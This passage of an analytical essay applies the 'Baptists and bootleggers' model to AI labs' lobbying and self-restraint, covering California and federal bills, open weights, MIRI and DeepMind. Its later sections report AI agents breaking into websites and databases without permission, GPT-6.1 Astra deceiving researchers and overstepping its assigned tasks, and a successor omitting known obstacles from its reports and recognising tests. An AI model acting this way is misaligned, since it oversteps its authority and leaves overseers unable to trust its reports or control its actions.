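An outsider who knew only that the developer supported regulation could not tell which of these laws it wanted. However, the model includes no competing developers, so it cannot show whether a law would drive any out, and it measures public benefit only through safety. It proves only that industry support is compatible with a good law, which is not enough to judge any actual bill.

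People who study AI policy also worry about companies weakening regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews can show what informed people fear, but not how often capture happens. These fears also differ from Yandle's model, because a company that prevents regulation altogether doesn't need Baptists to argue for it.

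### Two California bills and a European code

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and test for catastrophic risks. Anthropic helped shape revisions to the bill. That August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He later said he had worried that precise tests would go out of date in such a fast-moving field, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports.

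OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing laboratory, supported it. Newsom vetoed it. If the bill had mainly protected large laboratories, more of them would probably have supported it. OpenAI opposed it even though Altman had asked for licences, a much stricter form of control, the year before. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. That may have been its real reason, but a company also risks less by supporting a law that nobody has drafted than one that a governor might sign.

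The next bill, SB 53, fits the fifth prediction better. It became law in September 2025 and relies mostly on disclosure. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", such as publishing safety policies and system cards. Companies that break their published commitments can face fines.

A law that requires what companies already do stops them from abandoning the practice, and both Google and Meta had already fallen short in their reporting that year. A company that goes on reporting its risks has a commercial interest in preventing rivals from saving money by stopping. The public also has an interest in rivals continuing to report, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 is good evidence for the prediction but does little to show regulatory capture.

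In Europe, large AI companies could also choose to sign a Code of Practice as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. SB 53 and the Code cover similar subjects but differ in who gets the information.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers must publish it | Goes to the EU's AI Office; companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to deal with serious risks |
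| Report on a new model | Published at release, with a summary of the risk assessments | Goes to the AI Office, with the same limited duty to publish a summary |
| Serious incidents | Reported to a state office | Reported to the AI Office and national authorities |
| Trade secrets | Companies may remove them from published documents but must explain the omission | Companies may leave them out of the public summary |

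In August 2025, while California was still considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant with its rules if it had signed a parallel framework like the Code or reached a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, also wrote that OpenAI was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the Code, and that it had already agreed to let a federal centre test its models.

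OpenAI's concern about cost was reasonable. It warned of a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000 state bills, and describing the same test in several formats does nothing for safety. But the documents were not duplicates. Under the Code, companies report in detail to officials but tell the public little, and the federal tests concerned national security, an area where agencies rarely publish much. If California had agreed, OpenAI could have replaced public reports with confidential ones.

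OpenAI asked for credit when a developer *signs* a framework or *enters into* an agreement, which is easier than complying with one. Such a rule would also have favoured OpenAI over Meta, which had refused to sign the Code and was then the best-known American company releasing powerful open weights. OpenAI had already accepted the Code, while Meta would have had to sign it or meet California's rules separately. Yandle advised looking for this sort of detail, but the letter doesn't mention Meta, and OpenAI may have only wanted less paperwork. SB 53 became law without an exemption for companies that had signed the Code.

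OpenAI asked California to exempt smaller developers as well, which does not look like an attempt to keep out newcomers. In 2026 it listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported. In October 2025, however, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to have backed the bill. Perhaps OpenAI began supporting SB 53 after it passed, when opposing it would have achieved little.

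### The charge against Anthropic

Two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic for its part in such laws. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He opposed separate state rules because he thought they would slow American companies in a race with China.

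Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had come from OpenAI, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) answered more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He said he would prefer one national standard but could not wait for Congress.

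Both sides had money at stake. Sacks came from an industry that invests in start-ups, and Reid Hoffman, who publicly defended Anthropic, is a partner in a firm that had invested in it. On SB 53, Amodei has the better argument, because a law that doesn't apply to a start-up can hardly raise its costs. But a large company can also use regulation against other large companies, which the exemption doesn't address.

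The White House's record also weakens the argument about start-ups. Early in 2026, Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans, with the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died. The bill mostly spared start-ups, so concern for them cannot explain much of the opposition. The wish to avoid different rules in every state explains it better.

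Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Amodei, responding to comments by the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast Sacks co-hosts, wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed the largest developers and helped smaller ones. Sacks then warned that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei. Kahn granted that large restaurant chains find it easier to comply with food-safety rules, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and argued that its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison counters the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about an industry in which only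 a few companies can afford to train the best models.

The most specific version of the charge came that October, after Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. The draft defined a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A competing bill in the House of Representatives set the threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

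Sacks's point about the threshold is good because anyone can check it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass a fixed threshold each year, even if their models fall further behind the best. A bootlegger who wanted to burden future competitors quietly would choose a low number and leave it unchanged. But Anthropic may have had a more innocent reason for choosing 10<sup>25</sup>, since the EU's AI Act uses the same figure. Anthropic's willingness or refusal to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper would be better evidence of its motives than the original figure.

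### Open weights in the companies' proposals

Closed laboratories that wanted the law to remove their open rivals would probably ask for limits on releasing weights. The American government considered such limits in 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It did not rule out later restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

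Neither of the two leading closed laboratories has publicly asked Congress for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that he wanted rules that left room for these models and addressed their particular risks. OpenAI went further the following month, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models competed on cost and control and were not at the frontier. OpenAI had also signed a public letter supporting open weights.

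These statements count against the simplest version of the capture story. But OpenAI risks fairly little by making them, because its support for open models will conflict with its support for frontier rules only when an open model is powerful enough for those rules to cover it, which Lehane expects to happen. OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring inside the laboratories. An open-weight developer could comply with that, since it can monitor its own staff and tests as well as anyone. If Congress extended the duty to monitoring everyone who uses a released model, no open-weight developer could comply, and the law would become what OpenAI says it opposes. A sincere supporter of open weights should therefore want the bill to specify where the duty ends.

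### Mandatory national rules

OpenAI made its statement about open weights on 9 September 2026, as part of a call for mandatory national safety rules. It asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. The rules would apply only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. OpenAI said it would support state laws until Congress acted, and it endorsed four California bills that day. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Governor Newsom signed two of them the same day, one on independent evaluation and the other on standards for AI auditors.

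NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the call as a reversal, reporting that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills it now endorsed. OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' abilities. Its new position was closer to Anthropic's. Critics close to the White House objected that the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs.

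OpenAI was already doing much of what it requested, or soon would be. It had let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it was developing its own system for reporting incidents, which it hoped would inform federal policy. Writing the first version of a procedure and then offering it to Congress as a template fits the fifth prediction.

One of OpenAI's requests is harder to reconcile with the prediction. It wanted a rule requiring companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models broke into during testing. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a message board, and Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. The requested rule was therefore stricter than OpenAI's own recent conduct. By September, OpenAI might have expected Congress to impose such a rule anyway, in which case it gave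 up little by supporting it. Still, a company that only wanted to turn its current practices into law would not have asked for this rule.

Six days later, OpenAI endorsed parts of an actual bill, the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits. The bill, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July, would also require model cards, risk management plans and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). How much the audits would reveal depends on who controls publication, which the laboratories and their evaluators were already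 arguing about.

The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Technology companies had wanted this kind of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, for years. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that broad preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

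Preemption lets a company use the same bill to support disclosure and limit it. A strong federal standard gives the public a rule that applies in every state, but companies can use a weak one to get rid of stricter state rules while truthfully saying that they supported a safety law.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill showed how much the strength of the standard matters. It would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and pay for independent evaluations, and it would override some state laws, including some of California's. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own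 AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Safety advocates would normally be Anthropic's Baptists, but they objected to its leaked AI bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they were "viscerally angry" and thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules, complained in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill gave up important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests ahead of safety.

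Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was milder. He thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker in two important ways, since it gave officials almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. Those two powers could burden Anthropic most, and without the power to write rules, officials could not easily require more than companies already disclosed.

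Bullock also suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit those powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company that wants protection from its own government is acting in its own interest, but it gains no rent, because its rivals get the same protection.

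Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. He said any preemption should be narrow, and promised to revise the text so that states kept an important role in matters such as standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that the draft fell short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as the condition for overriding state law. Anthropic had moved towards the Baptists because they read the details and objected publicly. Their scrutiny of the bootlegger differs from Yandle's story, in which the churches watched the bars on the bootleggers' behalf.

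The bargaining changed again in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. As of the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose when AI systems help to build new models. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the CCIA still wanted one standard for all 50 states, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

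The original bill combined a national minimum for every large rival with protection from stricter state laws. Trahan's version keeps the minimum but drops the protection. If OpenAI and Anthropic support it anyway, they will be accepting duties beyond their present practice, which they should resist if the fifth prediction is right.

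## Cases the model does not explain

In several well-known decisions by AI labs, either the Baptist or the bootlegger was missing or opposed restraint. The table lists who wanted restraint in each case and what the model would predict.

| Decision | Who wanted restraint | What the model would predict |
|---|---|---|
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute keeps its research private (2018) | Safety researchers | The policy fades, because nobody profits from it |
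| Anthropic holds back its first Claude (2022) | Safety-minded founders | A short delay at most |
| Meta gives away its Llama models (from 2023) | Mainly critics outside Meta | Release continues while it pays |
| Google DeepMind delays papers (2025) | Commercial leadership | The company gives a safety reason for the delay |
| OpenAI releases open-weight models (2025) | Safety staff, with less commercial support than before | Restraint ends where rivals have removed the profit |
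| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Safety staff, perhaps with the lawyers | The limits loosen and a replacement soon goes on sale |

### Secrecy at a non-profit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was funded by donations and had nothing to sell. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

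Nate Soares, the executive director, explained the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update*. The institute was trying to clarify basic ideas, such as what it means for a machine to pursue a goal, so that later developers could build powerful AI they knew how to direct. Soares could not tell in advance what else clearer ideas might make possible, and he gave interval arithmetic and probability theory as contrasting examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so MIRI could safely publish something like it. Researchers relied on probability theory to invent neural networks that can recognise a cat in a photograph, although the theory can't do this by itself. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of the AI it feared.

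Soares also had reasons that were less about danger. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead tended to avoid having it, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted outsiders got much from them. He compared the policy to the "stealth mode" that some start-up founders find helpful. He thought faster research would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so these were still a Baptist's reasons. But researchers also benefit personally when they no longer have to defend their intuitions to critics.

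He expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, get useful criticism and work with outsiders. MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of these difficulties, but by 2018 money was less of a problem. In the terms of the invented laboratory, MIRI's safety weight need not have changed, because MIRI now had less to lose from restraint.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected, and its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as writing that the new research directions had "largely failed". The secrecy continued, and according to the same document, staff also kept most of the institute's other research private by default. The institute described its funding as good and did not run a fundraiser that winter, so secrecy had evidently not driven away too many donors.

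The policy therefore lasted at least two years without a bootlegger. This does little to weaken Yandle's claim about laws, because a law has opponents and a coalition helps overcome them. MIRI had no such fight to win, since nobody there lost sales when a paper stayed private. But the case does count against any version of the model in which moral conviction alone can never sustain secrecy.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

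In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab had begun waiting six months to release "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models.

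DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with the scientists' account, since an embargo only postpones a paper, though six months is a long head start in this field.

The embargo had a clear commercial motive, since investors had worried that Google was losing its early lead to OpenAI, and DeepMind had become central to Google's attempt to catch up. The adapted version of Yandle's model predicted that a company hiding its methods would look for a safety reason for doing so, because researchers resent secret methods more than closed weights. But in the published accounts, the embargo depends on whether a paper is strategic, and nobody mentions danger. The accounts also describe no similar embargo for biology, where misuse could be at least as harmful but Google was not losing to OpenAI.

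DeepMind may not have needed a moral justification for its publication embargo by 2025. OpenAI had been secretive about its best models for two years, so DeepMind scientists who disliked the embargo had fewer open laboratories to move to. The EFF had warned in 2019 that secrecy at a respected laboratory could make others think secrecy was acceptable. If that happened, OpenAI's Baptists indirectly helped DeepMind's bootleggers. But the same reasoning would make the Baptists partly responsible for every trade secret since GPT-2, and competition explains the embargo without them.

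Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing the first kind fits the prediction that companies will publish less when findings are bad for business. The second kind is more puzzling, because Google would gain if customers learned about a rival's flaws. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would retaliate, or wanted, for safety reasons, to give it time to fix the weaknesses.

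This evidence has limits. The scientists were anonymous, and someone whose paper has failed a review may prefer to blame commercial motives. The critic quoted by The Next Web, who warned that the rules would stifle innovation, heads the start-up Iris.ai, and small AI companies benefit from research that Google pays for and gives away.

### Meta and OpenAI give weights away

Meta's profit motive favoured release. The company makes most of its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models was not its business model. By giving Llama away, Meta could attract outside developers who would improve the software, avoid depending on another company's model, and make it harder for OpenAI to charge high prices. Zuckerberg also argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and be safer because more people could examine them.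 Moral and commercial arguments therefore both supported openness rather than withholding, as they had when Google provided free computing for the GPT-2 copies.

Yandle's advice to read the details works well for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Its licence let most businesses use the model for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. A belief in openness explains the free release but not this restriction, which affected only a few giant companies, several of them Meta's competitors.

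Meta later turned to closed models for its most capable systems. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta was then spending heavily to catch up with the leading labs. The timing fits *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, in which a developer limits its openness when it hopes to lead. On this reading, Meta became more cautious about open release when it began to hope for rents from its models.

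The safety explanation also fits, because a more capable model is usually more dangerous. A better test would be whether Meta also withheld models no more capable than those anyone could already download, since withholding these would do little for safety.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. This was about seven months after DeepSeek's success and Altman's remark that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a more capable model, and kept its weights closed.

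The fourth prediction was that labs would stop holding back once doing so no longer earned them economic rent. OpenAI released the weights of models roughly as capable as those DeepSeek and others were already giving away, and kept closed the better models that customers would still pay for. This is what the prediction implies, but a company concerned only with safety might have made the same choice, since similar models were already open.

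Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model on biology and hacking to find out how harmful a malicious user could make it, and concluded that the result stayed below the "High" risk level in its own safety framework. It had also postponed the release in July to run more tests, noting that it could not take the weights back. These precautions, which delayed the release by some weeks, make it unlikely that OpenAI ignored safety, but they don't show what it would have done if the tests had gone badly and the commercial case for release had still been strong.

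Neither company's change of policy really tests the fourth prediction, because profit and danger pointed the same way each time.

### What Anthropic gave up by waiting

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

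*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the best-known argument that this delay reveals something about Anthropic's motives. The paper is mainly about how governments can make their promises about AI believable. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes costly signals as pledges or actions for which someone will suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they fail to follow through. The full paper distinguishes four kinds, which the examples below apply to a laboratory.

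| Kind of signal | When the price falls due | Example for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | Publishing conditions for building a stronger model |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Paying for outside tests before a release |
| Instalment cost | Over time, with no way to recover it | Losing revenue each month that a model stays unreleased |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but later benefits can offset it | Research into more interpretable models |

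The last example comes from CSET and shows why the distinction matters. Research that makes a model easier to understand may later make it easier to sell, so a company might pay for it without caring much about safety. "Decoding Intentions" treats Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost, because the company could not recover the months of lost revenue. It argues that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, showed that it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious commercial reason to praise its competitor.

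Anthropic may not have expected to lose much by delaying the release of its chatbot, because few people knew in the summer of 2022 how much a chatbot would be worth. The delay looks like a large loss in hindsight because ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. It also saved Anthropic some money, since the company was small and would have needed staff and computers to run a public service.

The public mostly learned about the decision to hold Claude back after it was over, in 2023. Rivals could not respond to restraint they had not heard about, so it was a poor signal. But the silence also makes publicity a less likely motive, because a company that wanted attention would have announced the decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

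Anthropic's behaviour changed as its business grew. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its rivals' models, which disappointed some people who had understood that the company would avoid taking the lead. In 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had committed to limits on developing stronger models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* interprets the new version as the end of an experiment in self-government, leaving "no commitments, only statements of intent". It argues that outsiders now have to trust the company's judgment, though it does not accuse Anthropic of ceasing to care about safety.

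This history fits the first prediction, that labs will mostly restrain themselves in profitable ways. Anthropic waited while it had few customers and began competing openly after it had gained many. Its leaders could reply that waiting would also have achieved less by 2024, because several other companies were already selling strong models.

### GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills

OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra are a better test because they restrict something that customers would pay for. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws even in well-protected systems. OpenAI sold the model widely but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that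 it would later expand access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI earns no rent by refusing to help a security company with its work, because the refusal does not stop a rival from selling the same help, and the customer may go there instead. The limits may still benefit OpenAI commercially in other ways. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks before, and a customer who used Astra for a similar attack could have exposed the company to lawsuits and worse publicity. Warning that some features are too dangerous for the public also advertises the model, as critics said about GPT-2. OpenAI gave this warning in the same week as a slogan about a new era.

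OpenAI tightened the limits in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI admitted that the stricter defaults would block some legitimate research, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was less useful than its predecessor even for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give a version that refused less only to a smaller group it had approved separately, under the name Daybreak Red, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

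Competition was strong at the time, and OpenAI cut the price of Astra for developers by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet it made its new model worse than its old one at something people wanted to buy. Commercial pressure might have led the company to loosen restrictions that annoyed its customers, so this decision is some of the best evidence from 2026 against a simple profit explanation.

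The evidence is not conclusive. The price cut may reflect lower costs, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. The stricter refusals also made up for a weakness, since OpenAI adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse after early tests showed it was easier than GPT-6 Astra to trick into breaking its rules. Liability could explain the limits just as well as conscience could. In that case OpenAI had a selfish reason for restraint, though still no rent to protect.

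### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but that in testing it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reports that the model failed to meet safety standards.

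Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Both safety problems are also product defects, because a business that leaves an agent to work unattended needs it to stay within its permissions and report honestly. The safety team and the product team could therefore each have opposed the release for their own reasons.

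Legal risk would also have been a reason for caution. OpenAI's agents had already entered American government websites and an Australian health database without permission. The Citizen reports that the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that same week that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Selling a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend to a regulator.

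The cancellation also cost less than it first appeared to. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI gave up only the extra money that customers would have paid for an upgrade, along with any customers who left for a rival. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned. If, for illustration, the upgrade would have raised Astra's sales by 5%, the longest possible wait would have cost OpenAI a little over two days' worth of Astra's usual sales.

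It is also unclear whether OpenAI held the replacement to the same standard. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The system card for GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most such tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", which is close to Jain's second complaint about GPT-6.1. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

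GPT-6.1 may have been much worse on the same measure, in which case OpenAI's standard did not change. Both models' scores on the same tests would show whether it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) disclosed the problem on a page titled "Blocker Deception", and the company said it was investigating the cause. But OpenAI still released a model that was worse than the one already on sale in a respect it had recently treated as a reason to cancel a release.

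OpenAI also had strong reasons not to wait longer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The episode is consistent with the first prediction, which allowed for short delays.

### Two motives in one person

Yandle's model assumes two separate groups. This fits Sunday closing laws, where the Baptists and the bootleggers were mostly different people, but the founder of an AI laboratory may belong to both groups. The example of the invented laboratory avoided this difficulty by using separate numbers for the safety weight and the risk reduction. In practice, a founder has to estimate the risk reduction, and her interests can influence her estimate. When rivals offered good open models, the invented laboratory earned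 10 less from an API than from opening its weights, and the API reduced risk by 7 units. A founder with a safety weight of 2 would value that reduction at 14 and choose the API. But if the prospect of losing money led her to halve her estimate to 3.5 units, she would value the reduction at 7 and open the weights. To an outsider, she would look the same as a founder who cared half as much about safety.

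This bias can also favour secrecy, for example when a founder who profits from closed models comes to believe that open ones are very dangerous. An outsider could look for it by comparing what an executive says about similar models from different companies. If she says a rival's model is too dangerous to release but her own equally capable model is safe enough, self-interest has probably affected her estimate, even if she believes what she says.

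### Motives and merits

Knowing why a lab withheld something does not settle whether it should have. MIRI's researchers appear to have been sincere, but that does not show that their secrecy was useful. Outsiders have not seen the withheld ideas, so they cannot tell whether secrecy kept a dangerous one from spreading. The secrecy may also have prevented someone from pointing out earlier that the research was not making progress.

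Even if OpenAI's lawyers had demanded GPT-6.2's cybersecurity limits only to avoid lawsuits, the limits would still stop an attacker who had no other way of getting the same help. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae reports that those flaws are going through responsible disclosure, but a criminal with the same access could have exploited them instead. The limits also hinder researchers who would have found and reported other flaws. Whether the limits do more good than harm depends on how many attackers and defenders they stop and what alternatives each group has, not on OpenAI's motives.

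Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do next. A company that restricts a dangerous feature only because of legal risk may drop the restriction if Congress protects the company from lawsuits. Someone who thinks the restriction is good policy would then want a law to keep it in place, whatever the company's reasons for adopting it.

### Four rival explanations

Critics say that Yandle's model can be made to fit almost anything, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows how easily this could happen. A defender can point out that the cancellation was short and cost the company little, as the first prediction implies. A critic can reply that the company cancelled its most advanced product for safety reasons, which a bootlegger would not do. Each can claim the case unless they agreed beforehand how long and how expensive a delay had to be to count against the model.

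It also helps to compare the model with simpler explanations that need no coalition.

| Explanation | Case it fits best | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade secrecy | DeepMind's embargo | A company withholds harmless but valuable details, and publishes them once rivals have caught up |
| Publicity | GPT-2 | A company announces what it is withholding when there is an audience, and rarely withholds anything quietly |
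| Fear of liability | GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint tightens after lawsuits or investigations and loosens when the law protects the company, while the danger stays the same |
| A correct response to rising risk | GPT-6.2's cybersecurity limits | Restraint follows the measured danger, even for abilities with no commercial value, and loosens as defences improve |

If the scientists' account is right, trade secrecy is enough to explain the DeepMind case without a coalition. Publicity is a much weaker explanation. It cannot account for Anthropic's quiet delay in 2022, and cancelling a model because it deceived its makers is unlikely to attract business customers.

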